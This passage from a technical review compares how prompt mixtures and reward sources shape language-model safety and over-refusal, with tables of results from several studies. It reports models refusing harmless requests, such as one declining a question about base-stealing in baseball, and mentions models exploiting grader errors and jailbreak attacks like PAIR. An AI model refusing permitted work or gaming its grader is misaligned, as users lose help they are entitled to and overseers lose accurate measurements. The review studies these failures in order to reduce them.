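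The fine-tuning data can't explain much of the difference. After fine-tuning, the model trained on human answers and the one trained on machine-written answers were within 2 points of each other on both rates. They diverged only during reinforcement learning, when the human reward lowered compliance by 13 points and the helpfulness reward raised it by 6.

The largest effect of the rules was on the wording of refusals. Under the helpfulness reward alone, the share of harmful prompts that drew a refusal in the ideal style fell from 56% after fine-tuning to zero. With the rules added, the share was 77%. Safety and compliance rates don't reflect this change, since a judgmental or long-winded refusal still counts as safe.

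The swaps changed discrimination (d′) much less than they changed the rates. All four models had a d′ of about 3, compared with 2.5 after fine-tuning, and adding the rules to the human reward left d′ almost unchanged. By this estimate, the rules mainly moved that model to a better-balanced point on its trade-off curve. Its F1 score rose from 85.7 to 93.9, which looks like a large overall improvement, but F1 favors balance. The d′ estimate is imprecise because small errors in a rate near 100% change it a lot. If the true safety rate under the human reward were 98.9% instead of 99.3%, which is within the reported error, d′ would be 3.0.

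Two other results on the medium model show how changing a reward's details can affect safety and compliance. Mu and colleagues tried simple weights set by hand, with 1 for an ideal answer, −1 for disallowed content and values in between for other faults. Safety was 96.2% and compliance was 90.3%. When they made the rules stronger by multiplying these weights by ten, safety rose 2.4 points to 98.6% and compliance fell 2.6 points to 87.7%.

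Both hand-set versions refused more harmless prompts than the fitted one, perhaps because of the weights. An ideal refusal of a harmful prompt scores 2 more than an answer with disallowed content, but an ideal answer to a harmless prompt scores only 1.33 more than a needless refusal. Where the model can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart, an equal mixture would therefore favor refusal, as in the toy case.

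The researchers also trained a model with the human safety data cut to 518 answers, the number they had labeled by hand to develop the rules. Its safety was 94.9% and its compliance 71.5%, giving a d′ of about 2.2, far lower than with the full human data or the rules. They describe this model as slightly worse than the others on both measures, but its compliance was 22 points below that of the model trained with rules, and its safety was about the same. A poor reward model can therefore worsen the trade-off itself. This comparison is less controlled than the swaps in the table, because the fine-tuning answers also changed and the two sets of labels came from different people.

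All these rates may be biased because an automatic grader produced them using the same statements that make up the rule-based reward. Any grading mistake the model learned to exploit in training could also raise its test score. The researchers averaged five checkpoints from late in each run, which reduces noise within a run but doesn't show how much results would vary between repeated runs.

### What people thought of the largest model

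A human evaluation of the largest model, comparable in size to GPT-4, avoids the problem of a shared grader. Researchers on the team labeled answers without knowing which model had written them. They classified 283 of the prompts as harmless and 70 as deserving a firm refusal.

| Training of the large model | Safety | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward, no safety prompts | 93.6% | 98.1% |
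| Human reward | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness reward and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Compared with human feedback, the rules raised compliance by 12 points and lowered safety by 3, similar to the result on the medium model. When asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, the model trained with the human reward apologized and refused, while the other two answered.

None of these comparisons changes only the reward. The helpful-only model was trained on no safety prompts, so the table's 3.7-point safety gain from the rules also includes the effect of new prompts and new fine-tuning answers. The human-reward and rule-based models were trained on the same prompts but with different fine-tuning answers, and the two methods labeled some prompts differently.

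The safety figures may also understate the differences on harmful requests. Mu and colleagues define safety as the share of answers without disallowed content, and the definition doesn't exclude answers to harmless prompts. If the human evaluation counted all 353 answers, the helpful-only model gave about 22 unsafe ones, equal to nearly a third of the number of harmful prompts.

A separate test supports the same conclusion. It used 790 requests that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers' own grader rated 69% of the helpful-only model's answers safe, compared with 96% for the rule-based model and almost 100% for the human-reward model. Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta, rated 86% of the helpful-only model's answers safe but ranked the three models in the same order.

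Over-refusal also depended strongly on the test. On 198 harmless XSTest prompts, the human-reward model complied 95.5% of the time, 4 points less than the rule-based one. The human evaluation included these prompts too, so most of its needless refusals probably came from its other 85 or so harmless prompts. Those were real requests that the moderation model had flagged but the evaluators considered acceptable. Testing on XSTest alone would have made the choice of reward look much less important.

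### Splitting the gain between prompts and reward

One series of medium-sized models comes close to comparing prompt mixture and reward source directly. The baseline, trained only on helpful data, scored 84.9% on safety and 95.6% on compliance. Adding safety prompts and machine-written safety answers, with the helpfulness reward unchanged, raised safety to 89.2% and left compliance the same. Adding the rules to the reward then raised safety to 94.5% and lowered compliance to 93.7%. Safety rose 4.3 points with the new data and 5.3 with the new reward, but each gain has a standard error of about 2 points, so they are too close to rank.

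Besides prompts for reinforcement learning, the new data included ideal answers that the model imitated during fine-tuning. In another run, Mu and colleagues kept the safety prompts and the rules but left out those answers. Safety was about the same as before, at 95.8%, but compliance was 88.8%, compared with 93.7% with the answers. The answers therefore had a separate effect, mainly on over-refusal. The study includes no model with the rules but without the safety prompts, so it can't show whether the reward would have contributed as much if it had been added before the prompts.

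Grading safety prompts by the rules alone, without the helpfulness score, had a smaller effect, with safety at 94.1% and compliance at 91.3%. The rules already penalized refusals of harmless prompts, which may have kept the model from refusing everything, as models trained on harm-only rewards tend to do.

### Changing the prompts under the rule-based reward

Mu and colleagues also varied the training prompts while keeping the rule-based reward. They plotted these results but gave no table, so only the directions of the effects can be compared with the swaps. According to human labels, the default mixture had as many prompts that deserved compliance as prompts that deserved a firm refusal, and far fewer that deserved a gentle refusal.

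Training on a larger share of the available safety prompts made the model safer, but it also refused slightly more harmless requests. The style of its refusals improved most. The sweep partly tests the amount of safety training as well as the mixture, because the safety prompts already contain both harmful and harmless requests.

Changing the ratio of firm-refusal prompts to harmless ones produced a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. This resembles the effect of multiplying the hand-set weights and matches what the theory predicts for a scorer that rewards both refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. In this setup, a developer could probably adjust the balance through either the prompts or the reward. Without values for the ratio sweep, it is impossible to tell which can shift the balance further.

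Adding gentle-refusal prompts had a more specific effect. The model had responded poorly to users who wanted to harm themselves, so the researchers raised the ratio of these prompts to harmless ones from about 1:4 to about 1:1. The style of its gentle refusals improved, and the other safety measures did not get worse. The reward had included rules for such answers all along, but the model had trained on too few of the prompts to which they applied.

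The size of the grading model affected compliance more than safety. As the grader got larger, over-refusal fell while safety stayed about the same. Tests of the reward itself suggest why. The researchers measured how often the combined reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one:

| Type of prompt | Smallest grader | Small | Medium | Largest grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm refusal | 5.2% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
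| Gentle refusal | 23.2% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Compliance | 32.7% | 17.3% | 5.4% | 1.5% |

Weak graders made most of their mistakes on prompts that deserved compliance. A model trained with such a grader still gets reliable feedback on harmful requests, but its feedback on harmless ones often favors a worse answer. Lee and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o mini pointed to a similar problem. The smallest grader judged fewer than half of the individual statements correctly on average, yet the error rate on firm refusals was low, which suggests that the fitted weights can compensate for many wrong judgments.

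### The harmful share under four training methods

Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts in the mixture under four training methods. Their method, Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety (TARS), uses reinforcement learning on a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They compared it with reinforcement learning without reasoning, supervised fine-tuning, and a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

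The researchers trained a model with each method at each of the five shares of harmful prompts, from 10% to 90%, for 20 models in all. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions and half were borderline. The three methods with reasoning started from the same lightly fine-tuned model, while the version without reasoning was trained on answers alone in both stages. For supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated eight answers per prompt from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. For DPO, the researchers ranked eight answers per prompt using the same reward as in TARS. They also matched the amount of computation.

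The experiments used four kinds of attack on HarmBench's 400 text behaviors to measure safety, and XSTest's harmless prompts to measure compliance. With both reinforcement learning methods, training on a larger share of harmful prompts made the model safer and less compliant. With supervised fine-tuning and DPO, changing the share had little effect, and other training settings did not help. TARS had the best trade-off curve between safety and compliance, and even reinforcement learning without reasoning did better overall than supervised fine-tuning with reasoning.

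The weak response of supervised fine-tuning can be reconciled with the sweeps in the previous section, where changing the mixture moved refusal rates by tens of points. The largest effects there came from leaving out a type of prompt or replacing it, whereas every mixture in this study contained harmful, benign and borderline prompts. Under the theory, shares should matter less when every type is present and the model can learn the right answer to each. Kim and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning easily overfitted to its training prompts, and a model that learns its training answers one by one is under little pressure to trade safety on one prompt for compliance on another.

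DPO used the same reward as TARS, but the model learned from a fixed set of answers instead of getting feedback on new ones of its own. The DPO result therefore suggests that the prompt shares mattered more when the model could try out answers and receive scores for them. If so, a developer can't simply add the effects of the mixture and the reward together, because the training method determines how strongly a change in the mixture affects the model.

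The choice of training method had a large effect by itself. Kim and colleagues compared TARS and supervised models trained on the same prompts, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. They tested the models with an attack called PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request. When the models finished their reasoning properly (about 95% of cases or more), TARS resisted 94% of the attacks and the supervised model 73%. The comparison changed more than the reward, since TARS learned from scores and the supervised model from examples.

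The starting model mattered too. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned the initial model for six passes at a higher learning rate, instead of three at a lower one, and then ran the same reinforcement learning. This produced a narrower and worse trade-off curve. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the model's answers, which left it with less to explore during reinforcement learning. A better mixture or reward would not necessarily make up for that loss.

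### Two remedies for blanket refusal

Kim and colleagues also tested whether changing the prompts or changing the reward would fix the same failure. In their early run on harmful prompts alone, the model's reasoning deteriorated and it refused even harmless and borderline requests.

One remedy was to add harmless prompts and score the answers to them with a general reward model, which measures how well an answer completes the task. Answers to harmful prompts were still scored with the safety reward. The other remedy was to keep the harmful prompts but replace the safety reward with the general reward model. The researchers also tried the general reward model with an even mixture of harmful and harmless prompts.

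All three approaches produced similar trade-off curves, but mixing in harmless prompts covered a wider range, including points with more safety and less compliance. These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's introduction to its method, which claims that mixing gave a better trade-off. The new reward and the new prompts were about equally good at avoiding the worst end of the trade-off, but the prompts gave developers more control over the balance between safety and compliance.

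This comparison directly addresses the choice between prompts and reward, but it does not fully separate them. The harmless prompts came with their own reward, so adding them also changed what training rewarded. If the safety reward had scored those prompts too, refusing any of them would have earned the maximum score. The experiment also used only one small model, and the researchers plot the curves without reporting the rates or their uncertainty.

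Adding harmless but borderline prompts to the mixture shifted the whole curve upward, whereas changing the share of harmful prompts moved the model along it. With the borderline prompts, the models with harmful shares of 50%, 70% and 90% complied more often while remaining about as safe.

Some of that improvement may reflect the choice of test. Kim and colleagues measured compliance mainly on XSTest's harmless prompts, which are borderline, so training on borderline prompts was likely to help. The training prompts came from a different set, OR-Bench, so the model still had to generalize. They also measured refusals on 500 ordinary WildChat requests, but they used that test to compare TARS with existing open models, not to isolate the effect of borderline prompts. The gain on ordinary requests could be much smaller.

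### Changes not aimed at safety

Ivison and colleagues crossed prompts and reward models more fully than the other teams. They used PPO to train a 13-billion-parameter model with every combination of four reward models and two prompt sets. One set came from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and rated answers. The other mixed in more math and coding prompts. Switching to the second set lowered average performance on 11 benchmarks by 0.3 to 0.7 points with every reward model. Changing the reward model moved the average by up to 1.2 points on the first set and 1.5 on the second.

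They report safety for only some of these models, as the average of how often the model avoids toxic text about particular groups and an F1 score for refusals on XSTest. The average therefore combines safety and compliance, and a change in one can hide a change in the other. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

| Training | 13-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
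|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 91.8 | 92.8 |
| Smaller reward model | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| 70-billion-parameter reward model | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| Same large reward model, more math and coding prompts | 92.7 | 91.0 |

Neither choice had a clear effect on safety. The larger reward model raised the safety score by less than half a point, and the new prompts raised it by 0.8 in one model and lowered it by 0.8 in the other. But the extra prompts contained math and code, not harmful requests, and the larger reward model learned from the same general preferences as the smaller one. The results show that improvements made for other purposes may leave safety unchanged, but they are weak evidence about prompts or rewards designed for safety.

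Changing the preference data had a much larger effect. With DPO, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 93.1 after training on a dataset that includes human judgments of harmlessness. It scored only 67.3 and 58.1 after training on two sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots. The researchers suggest that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. With PPO, the earlier Chatbot Arena set led to a score of 79.4, and four other datasets led to scores between 91.8 and 92.8.

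The reward may not be the only cause of this drop, because in the PPO runs each dataset supplied both the comparisons for the reward model and the prompts for the language model. Another comparison varied the source of the prompts within UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had judged all the answers. With DPO, safety scores ranged from 87.5 to 92.2. That range is much smaller than the gap between Chatbot Arena and the other datasets, which suggests that the preferences caused much of the drop. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the subsets varied in size from about 800 to about 21,000 examples.

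### Effect sizes side by side

The table lists the main comparisons from these studies. Numbers are changes in percentage points, except for Ivison and colleagues' combined score, which is in points. Where the researchers gave only plots or descriptions, the table gives only the direction of the change.

The largest measured effect in the table is from a reward change, a 16-point rise in compliance when OpenAI added rules to its human reward. But for most of the prompt changes, the table gives only the direction of the effect. Of the two prompt changes with numbers, one also changed the fine-tuning answers and the other wasn't aimed at safety, so the table can't establish that the reward has the larger effect. Only the series of medium-sized models has numbers for both kinds of change in safety training on the same model, and there new data and new rules raised safety by similar amounts.

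Changing the share of harmful prompts moved models along the trade-off curve between safety and compliance in both safety studies, and so did making the rules stronger. Borderline prompts and a larger grader each raised compliance while leaving safety about the same, and safety prompts combined with new fine-tuning answers raised safety with little change in compliance.

| Study | Change | What varied | Safety | Compliance | Evidence |
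|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | Rules added to human reward | Reward | −3.1 | +16.4 | Numbers |
| Mu and colleagues | Rules added to helpfulness reward | Reward | +5.3 | −1.9 | Numbers |
| Mu and colleagues | Hand-set rule weights multiplied by ten | Reward | +2.4 | −2.6 | Numbers |
| Mu and colleagues | Larger grader | Reward | About the same | Higher | Directions |
| Mu and colleagues | Safety prompts and fine-tuning answers added | Prompts and fine-tuning | +4.3 | 0.0 | Numbers |
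| Mu and colleagues | More of the safety prompts used | Prompts | Higher | Slightly lower | Directions |
| Mu and colleagues | More firm-refusal prompts per harmless prompt | Prompts | Higher | Lower | Directions |
| Mu and colleagues | More gentle-refusal prompts | Prompts | No harm reported | No harm reported | Directions |
| Kim and colleagues | Harmful share raised, reinforcement learning | Prompts | Higher | Lower | Directions |
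| Kim and colleagues | Harmful share raised, supervised or DPO | Prompts | Little change | Little change | Directions |
| Kim and colleagues | Borderline prompts added | Prompts | About the same | Higher | Directions |
| Kim and colleagues | General reward model on harmful prompts, instead of added harmless prompts | Both | Similar curve, narrower range | Similar curve, narrower range | Directions |
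| Ivison and colleagues | Larger reward model | Reward | +0.1 and +0.4, combined score | Included in combined score | Numbers |
| Ivison and colleagues | More math and coding prompts | Prompts | +0.8 and −0.8, combined score | Included in combined score | Numbers |

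## Why the two effects are hard to separate

OpenAI's rules raised compliance by 16 points by changing the reward, but the human reward they corrected was overcautious partly because of the data behind it. Most of the other comparisons also mix the effects of data and reward.

### A reward model has a data mixture of its own

The human reward in that comparison was a second attempt, made after the first produced the early model that refused every harmless prompt. Mu and colleagues traced the fault to the comparisons used to train the reward model. Annotators were told to collect four diverse answers to each prompt, but not how many harmless prompts needed a refusal among the four. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a badly rated refusal. With about 2,700 training prompts of each kind, the training data therefore contained roughly 2,700 good refusals and 900 bad ones.

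On harmless prompts, this reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers. Only 1% of its training data concerned safety. The rest concerned ordinary helpfulness and evidently did not train it to score refusals lower, perhaps because few of the answers in that data were refusals.

To repair the data, the researchers replaced one of the less-than-ideal answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, then trained a new reward model. The language model trained with it no longer refused everything.

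By the definitions used here, this was a reward effect. The scores for the language model's answers changed between the two runs, but nothing suggests that its own prompts did. A developer who downloaded the faulty reward model without its training data would see only that it scored answers badly.

But the repair consisted entirely of changing proportions in a dataset, which is the same kind of work as building a prompt mixture. The rating scale and the type of reward model stayed the same. It was not strictly a prompt change, though, because the researchers kept the prompts and replaced some of the answers. Calling this a reward effect is more useful for predicting what the language model will learn, but the fault is easier to find if we call it a data effect.

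The distinction also affects the 16-point result. The repaired reward model still produced a cautious language model, and it is unclear how much of that caution came from the annotators' judgment and how much from a remaining imbalance in their data. Further changes to the comparisons might have achieved part of what the rules did.

Guard models depend on their training data in the same way. In preliminary tests, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that doubling the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, starting from an even split, made the guard more permissive, and it relabeled some borderline cases from unsafe to safe. A later passage reports the opposite direction, so the evidence that the ratio matters is stronger than the evidence for which direction it shifts the guard. The Qwen team then used this sensitivity to train a strict guard and a loose one on different ratios, and marked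 text as "controversial" where the two disagreed. The guard-only reward counted controversial text as a failure, so the ratio in the guard's training data helped determine which answers earned a point.

The team also trained the guard on matched pairs, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a cake. Xue and colleagues used a similar remedy for over-refusal but applied it to the language model's own training data. The same idea about data can therefore change the reward in one study and the mixture in another.

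*Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) compared several models that could provide safety feedback, using a test set of answers labeled safe or unsafe. The models' accuracy varied widely, often because a model did much better on one class than on the other. Replacing one feedback model with another could therefore shift the balance between refusing and complying, even if the developer only wanted more accurate feedback.

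### Routing ties the prompts to the scorer

When Kim and colleagues vary the share of harmful prompts, they also change how often each scorer is used, because their recipe chooses the scorer by prompt type. At a harmful share of 10%, the moderation score applies to about 26 of the 256 answers in each training step and the general reward model to about 230. At 90%, those numbers are reversed. Borderline prompts, which make up half of the harmless ones, also fall from 45% of the mixture to 5%.

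With routing, and ignoring the drift penalty, the objective is

J = s · E_harmful[r_safety] + (1 − s) · E_harmless[r_helpful]

where s is the harmful share. The share of harmful prompts is also the weight on the safety reward. If a model refuses more as s rises, the sweep cannot show whether it learned from seeing more harmful requests or from getting more of its feedback from a scorer that ignores helpfulness.

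Repeating the sweep with the same scorer for every prompt would help separate the two effects. Kim and colleagues did this at only two shares of harmful prompts, 100% and 50%. Kim and Kumar also chose the scorer by prompt type in their later study of competing rewards. They used moderation scores for harmful prompts and the average of scores from a reward model and a GPT-5-mini judge for harmless ones.

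Routing also makes labeling errors matter more. If a harmless prompt is in the harmful pool, a helpful answer and a refusal both get full marks from the moderation score, so the prompt doesn't discourage over-refusal. If a harmful prompt is in the harmless pool, the reward is for completing the task, and a harmful answer may well score higher than a refusal.

### The same prompts can carry different labels

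Wrong or disputed labels are common enough to matter. Mu and colleagues had two sets of labels for the same 5,871 training prompts:

| Response the prompt deserves | Human labels | Automatic labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 2,679 | 2,855 | 85% |
| Firm refusal | 2,679 | 2,537 | 90% |
| Gentle refusal | 513 | 479 | 96% |

The agreement rates are percentages of the automatic labels. Applying them to these counts implies that about 700 prompts, or 12%, had different labels in the two sets.

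The runs with the human reward used human labels, which split evenly between firm refusal and compliance. The runs with rules used automatic labels, which were 47% firm refusal and 53% compliance. The researchers knew about this mismatch but did not rebalance the data, because they wanted every run to have the same prompts. The mixture therefore still shifted slightly toward compliance in the runs with rules.

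This shift probably explains only a small part of the 16-point gain. In the toy case, moving from an even split to 47% harmful lowers refusals by 3 points. But the relabeled prompts are not a random sample. Most are probably borderline, and borderline prompts affect over-refusal most.

Labels vary even more between studies. Qwen3Guard can treat controversial text as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the permissive setting). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares the model's prompt labels with those of public datasets using an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Switching the 4-billion-parameter version from strict to permissive lowered its score from 90.8 to 76.3 on the Aegis dataset and raised it from 69.5 to 82.8 on ToxicChat. A mixture that is half harmful by Aegis's standards could therefore be much less than half harmful by ToxicChat's. The team found that datasets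 disagreed more about prompts than about answers, so the share of harmful prompts may be harder to compare across papers than safety rates.

### Earlier training may have set the behavior already

Most safety recipes begin with supervised fine-tuning, and a model can learn much of its refusal behavior there. The safety rates of the medium-sized models in the study by Mu and colleagues show how much this affects later comparisons. The table gives these rates, with the published headings corrected as before.

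| | No safety answers in fine-tuning | Machine-written safety answers |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 71.1% | 89.7% |
| After reinforcement learning with the helpfulness reward | 84.9% | 89.2% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model fine-tuned with safety answers scored 19 points higher on safety than the model without them, but afterward it scored only 4 points higher. The 4-point gap also includes the effect of safety prompts in the reinforcement learning stage, so the answers alone may have contributed even less. Reinforcement learning raised safety by 14 points in the model without safety answers and left the other model's safety unchanged.

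That 14-point rise cannot have come from safety prompts or a safety reward, because the run had neither. The researchers suspect that the helpfulness data encouraged politeness, which may go along with safety. The rise is nearly three times the 5-point gain from adding rules to the helpfulness reward. But the model trained with rules began at about 90% safety, so no reward could have raised its safety by more than about 10 points.

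Skipping the early imitation stage creates a different problem, because doing so may itself affect safety. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) tried reinforcement learning without that stage and reports a safety gap of more than 10 percent at three model sizes. It also dropped other parts of its method, so the missing imitation stage may account for only some of the gap.

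The best reward model can depend on the starting model, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found by training several starting models with several reward models. The most accurate reward model was not always the most effective. One reward model separated answers most sharply for every starting model and produced the largest gains in the scores it assigned, but it was inaccurate, so those gains did not carry over to the true objective. These experiments show why the effect of swapping reward models on one starting model may not hold for another, although they did not test refusal.

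Separate studies that share a starting model are also less independent than they look. Kim and Kumar started from a model that Kim and colleagues had fine-tuned. According to the earlier paper, that fine-tuning significantly reduced refusals and made the model slightly safer before any reinforcement learning.

### The grader may resemble the reward

Scoring answers with the same system in training and testing mainly biases reward swaps, because the scores favor whichever model trained with that system. In a mixture sweep, every model trains with the same reward, so much of the bias should cancel out. Mixture sweeps have a similar problem when the test prompts resemble some of the training prompts.

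Mu and colleagues reused the statements from their reward to grade answers, but on new prompts and with yes-or-no labels instead of probabilities. For the test on flagged WildChat requests, they also had two other systems grade the answers. The figures are the shares of answers each grader rated safe.

| Grader | Helpful-only model | Human-reward model | Rule-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements from the rule-based reward | 69.3% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
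| OpenAI's moderation model | 73.7% | 99.0% | 95.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 85.7% | 98.8% | 95.2% |

The rule-based model was 27 points safer than the helpful-only model when scored by the researchers' own grader, but 10 points safer when scored by Llama Guard 2, the only one of the three graders not used in training. The gap measured by the third grader, the moderation model, falls between these, but that model is not fully independent, because the researchers also used it to select the test prompts and to filter the synthetic answers for fine-tuning.

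The graders disagree almost entirely about the helpful-only model. The rule-based model's score drops by less than a point under Llama Guard 2, and it should have dropped sharply if the model had learned to exploit its grader. It is therefore more likely that OpenAI's grader applied a stricter or more specific policy, which only the models with safety training had learned to follow, than that the overlap inflated the effect of the rules. In either case, the measured size of that effect depends heavily on the grader, while the gap between the human-reward and rule-based models is 3 or 4 points with all three graders.

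Refusals are easier to grade. On XSTest's harmless prompts, the researchers' grader and a separate GPT-4 grader never differed by more than half a point. So overlap is probably a bigger concern for safety rates than for over-refusal rates.

Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by training with moderation scores and testing with other classifiers. Kim and Kumar only partly avoided it, because they used the same moderation system to reward a model for giving a safe answer after harmful reasoning and to measure how often it did so.

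*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) measured how much of the variation in safety scores came from the model under test, the model that questioned it and the judge that graded it. The model under test accounted for the most, even among models that differed only in size, which is some reassurance about graders in general. The paper also notes that differences in how strictly judges grade cancel out when one judge scores both models in a comparison. This requires the judge to be equally strict with both, which may not be true if it helped to train one of them.

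### The range of options can decide the result

Even without these confounds, the result depends on which rewards and mixtures a researcher compares. Including a bad enough reward or an extreme enough mixture can make that factor appear to have the larger effect. The human-reward and rule-based versions of OpenAI's largest model were 12 points apart on compliance. Including the discarded reward model, which led to no compliance at all, would widen the range to about 97 points.

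Extreme mixtures can have large effects too. *AgentAlign* (2025) trained a model to act as an agent, then repeated the training with different parts of the data left out. Without the benign requests, the model's score on benign tasks fell from 64.2% to around 35%, and it refused more of them. Without the harmful requests, it lost most of its safety training. Leaving out data from other public sources had a fairly small effect. Because the effect depended so much on which data was left out, an average across the three runs would mean little.

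Researchers also can't easily tell in advance how much two rewards differ. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave five reward models and a GPT-4o judge the same queries with five kinds of response, from flat refusal to full compliance. On 440 queries that looked harmful, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first, even when the user had stated a malicious motive. The others ranked it lower. Swapping one reward for another could therefore change which response is preferred or leave it the same, depending on the pair.

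Also, a range of rewards that looks sensible for one model may include a disastrous option for another. In *Don't Walk the Line*, a study of models whose answers pass through a safety filter, a guard-only reward worked best for the mid-sized models, but the small model came to refuse nearly everything.

### A crossed design

The usual way to separate two causes is to test every combination of them. Suppose a team chooses three rewards and three prompt mixtures and trains a model on each of the nine combinations with three random seeds, for 27 runs. Every run would use the same starting model, learning algorithm and number of steps. The prompt labels would stay fixed, and the grader would be independent of all three rewards.

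Let y_ijs be the result with reward i, mixture j and seed s. The standard model for such data is

y_ijs = μ + a_i + b_j + (ab)_ij + e_ijs

Here μ is the average of all the runs and e_ijs is the variation between seeds. The main effect of a reward, a_i, is the average of the nine runs with that reward minus μ. The main effect of a mixture, b_j, is defined in the same way. The interaction, (ab)_ij, is whatever the two main effects leave unexplained:

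(ab)_ij = (average for the combination) − (average for reward i) − (average for mixture j) + μ

If the prompt mixture and reward source don't interact, changing the mixture has the same effect with every reward source. Otherwise, the effect of changing either one depends on the other.

The next table uses invented numbers. Each is the percentage of borderline prompts that a model refuses, averaged over three seeds. The first reward is harm-only. The second adds a penalty for refusing harmless prompts, and the third also adds a helpfulness score on those prompts.

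| Reward (invented results) | 30% harmful | 50% harmful | 70% harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 78 | 84 | 90 | 84 |
| With refusal penalty | 12 | 20 | 37 | 23 |
| With penalty and helpfulness | 9 | 16 | 32 | 19 |
| Average | 33 | 40 | 53 | 42 |

The averages range from 19 to 84 across the three rewards, a spread of 65 points, and from 33 to 53 across the mixtures, a spread of 20. By this measure, the reward matters more than three times as much as the mixture.

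Few developers would ship a model trained with the harm-only reward. Without that row, the reward averages are 23 and 19, a difference of 4 points, while the mixture averages run from 10.5 to 34.5, a difference of 24. By this measure, the mixture now matters six times as much as the reward, although the individual results are the same.

The result from the full table can also reverse if the team adds a fourth mixture that contains only harmful prompts. The penalty and the helpfulness score would never apply to that mixture, so all three rewards would train the model identically. Suppose the model refused 97% of borderline prompts under each reward. The range for mixtures would rise to 64 points and the range for rewards would fall to 49, so the mixture would appear to have the larger effect even with the harm-only reward included.

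The mixture and the reward interact in the original nine results in the same way as in the toy case. Raising the harmful share from 30% to 70% adds 12 points of refusal with the harm-only reward but 25 with the refusal penalty. A single figure for the effect of the mixture would hide this difference.

The result can depend on the range of options compared, so the team should fix its options before training and exclude any it would not use. It could, for example, admit only rewards and mixtures that leave the model answering at least 95% of ordinary requests in a pilot run. It could also report the full table so that readers with other options in mind can recalculate the ranges. The team should report d′ as well, because two choices can change refusal rates equally while only one of them makes the model better at telling harmful requests from ordinary ones.

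### How much 27 runs could show

Three seeds per combination are enough to detect large main effects but not subtle interactions. Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 8 points, as Lee and colleagues' two Llama runs with the same reward suggest for attack success. Each reward average covers nine runs, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of 8 × √(2/9), or 3.8 points, and would have to reach about 8 points to be distinguishable from variation between seeds. An interaction compares two differences between single combinations, each averaged over three runs. Its standard error is 8 × √(4/3), or 9.2 points, so it would have to reach about 19 points.

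Seeds can matter this much outside safety training too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek, and two seeds of the same recipe averaged 76.2 and 68.7. The variation between seeds was larger than the effect of any data or recipe change it tested. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of that variation. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) calculated uncertainty for three trained scorers, first by resampling only the test prompts and then by resampling the seeds too. The second method gave wider intervals, but it had only three seeds to draw from.

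No safety study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested every combination of several rewards and several prompt mixtures, running each more than once. Most recent papers change one part of a method at a time. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), for example, removed a reward for safety reasoning in one test and the general reasoning data in another. Removing the reward made the model much less safe, while removing the data hurt its general abilities without making it safer. *SAVeR$^2$* did not test both removals together, so it can't show whether the reward would have mattered as much with different data.

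*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) added its components in sequence. The last two cut over-refusal on XSTest from 14.4% to 1.2%, but there might have been less over-refusal to remove if they had been added before the components meant to increase safety. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) compared rewards first, then tested new prompts and weaker classifiers only with the guard-only reward. This required fewer runs but left out the combinations that would reveal an interaction.

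Kim and colleagues crossed the prompt mixture with the training method rather than the reward, as did *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026). The second paper kept the number of harmful prompts fixed, varied the number of benign ones, and reports that its own method gave stable results across all the mixtures it tested. A team that tested prompt mixtures only with that method might conclude that the mixture hardly matters.

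The closest study to a crossed safety experiment is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). It divides the variation in jailbreak results among the data recipe, the base model and the seed used in later training, with up to three base models and four seeds for each. It calculates that reaching a standard error of 1 point would always take a larger design than any it measured. The reward is not one of the three factors, and a study that added it would need even more runs.

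## What each choice costs and where to spend effort

Researchers report the resources used for safety training in different units, including labels, dollars and days of computing, and often leave out the hours people worked. These figures aren't enough to price each choice, but they show which jobs need few resources and which need a full training run.

### What a reward source costs

Mu and colleagues labeled 518 answers by hand to tune the instructions for their grading model. Of these, 268 were for prompts that called for compliance and 250 for prompts that called for one of the two kinds of refusal. They ran the grader on these answers, looked at its mistakes, rewrote the instructions and repeated the cycle. Fitting the weights of the rules took only a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop.

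The work was greater than the figure of 518 suggests, because the researchers had to mark whether each statement was true of each answer. Even if they marked only the statements relevant to each type of prompt, they made about 7,600 yes-or-no judgments. They also labeled 1,338 test prompts by hand. During training, a grader about the size of GPT-4 had to check at least 13 statements per answer, and the laptop figure doesn't include that computation.

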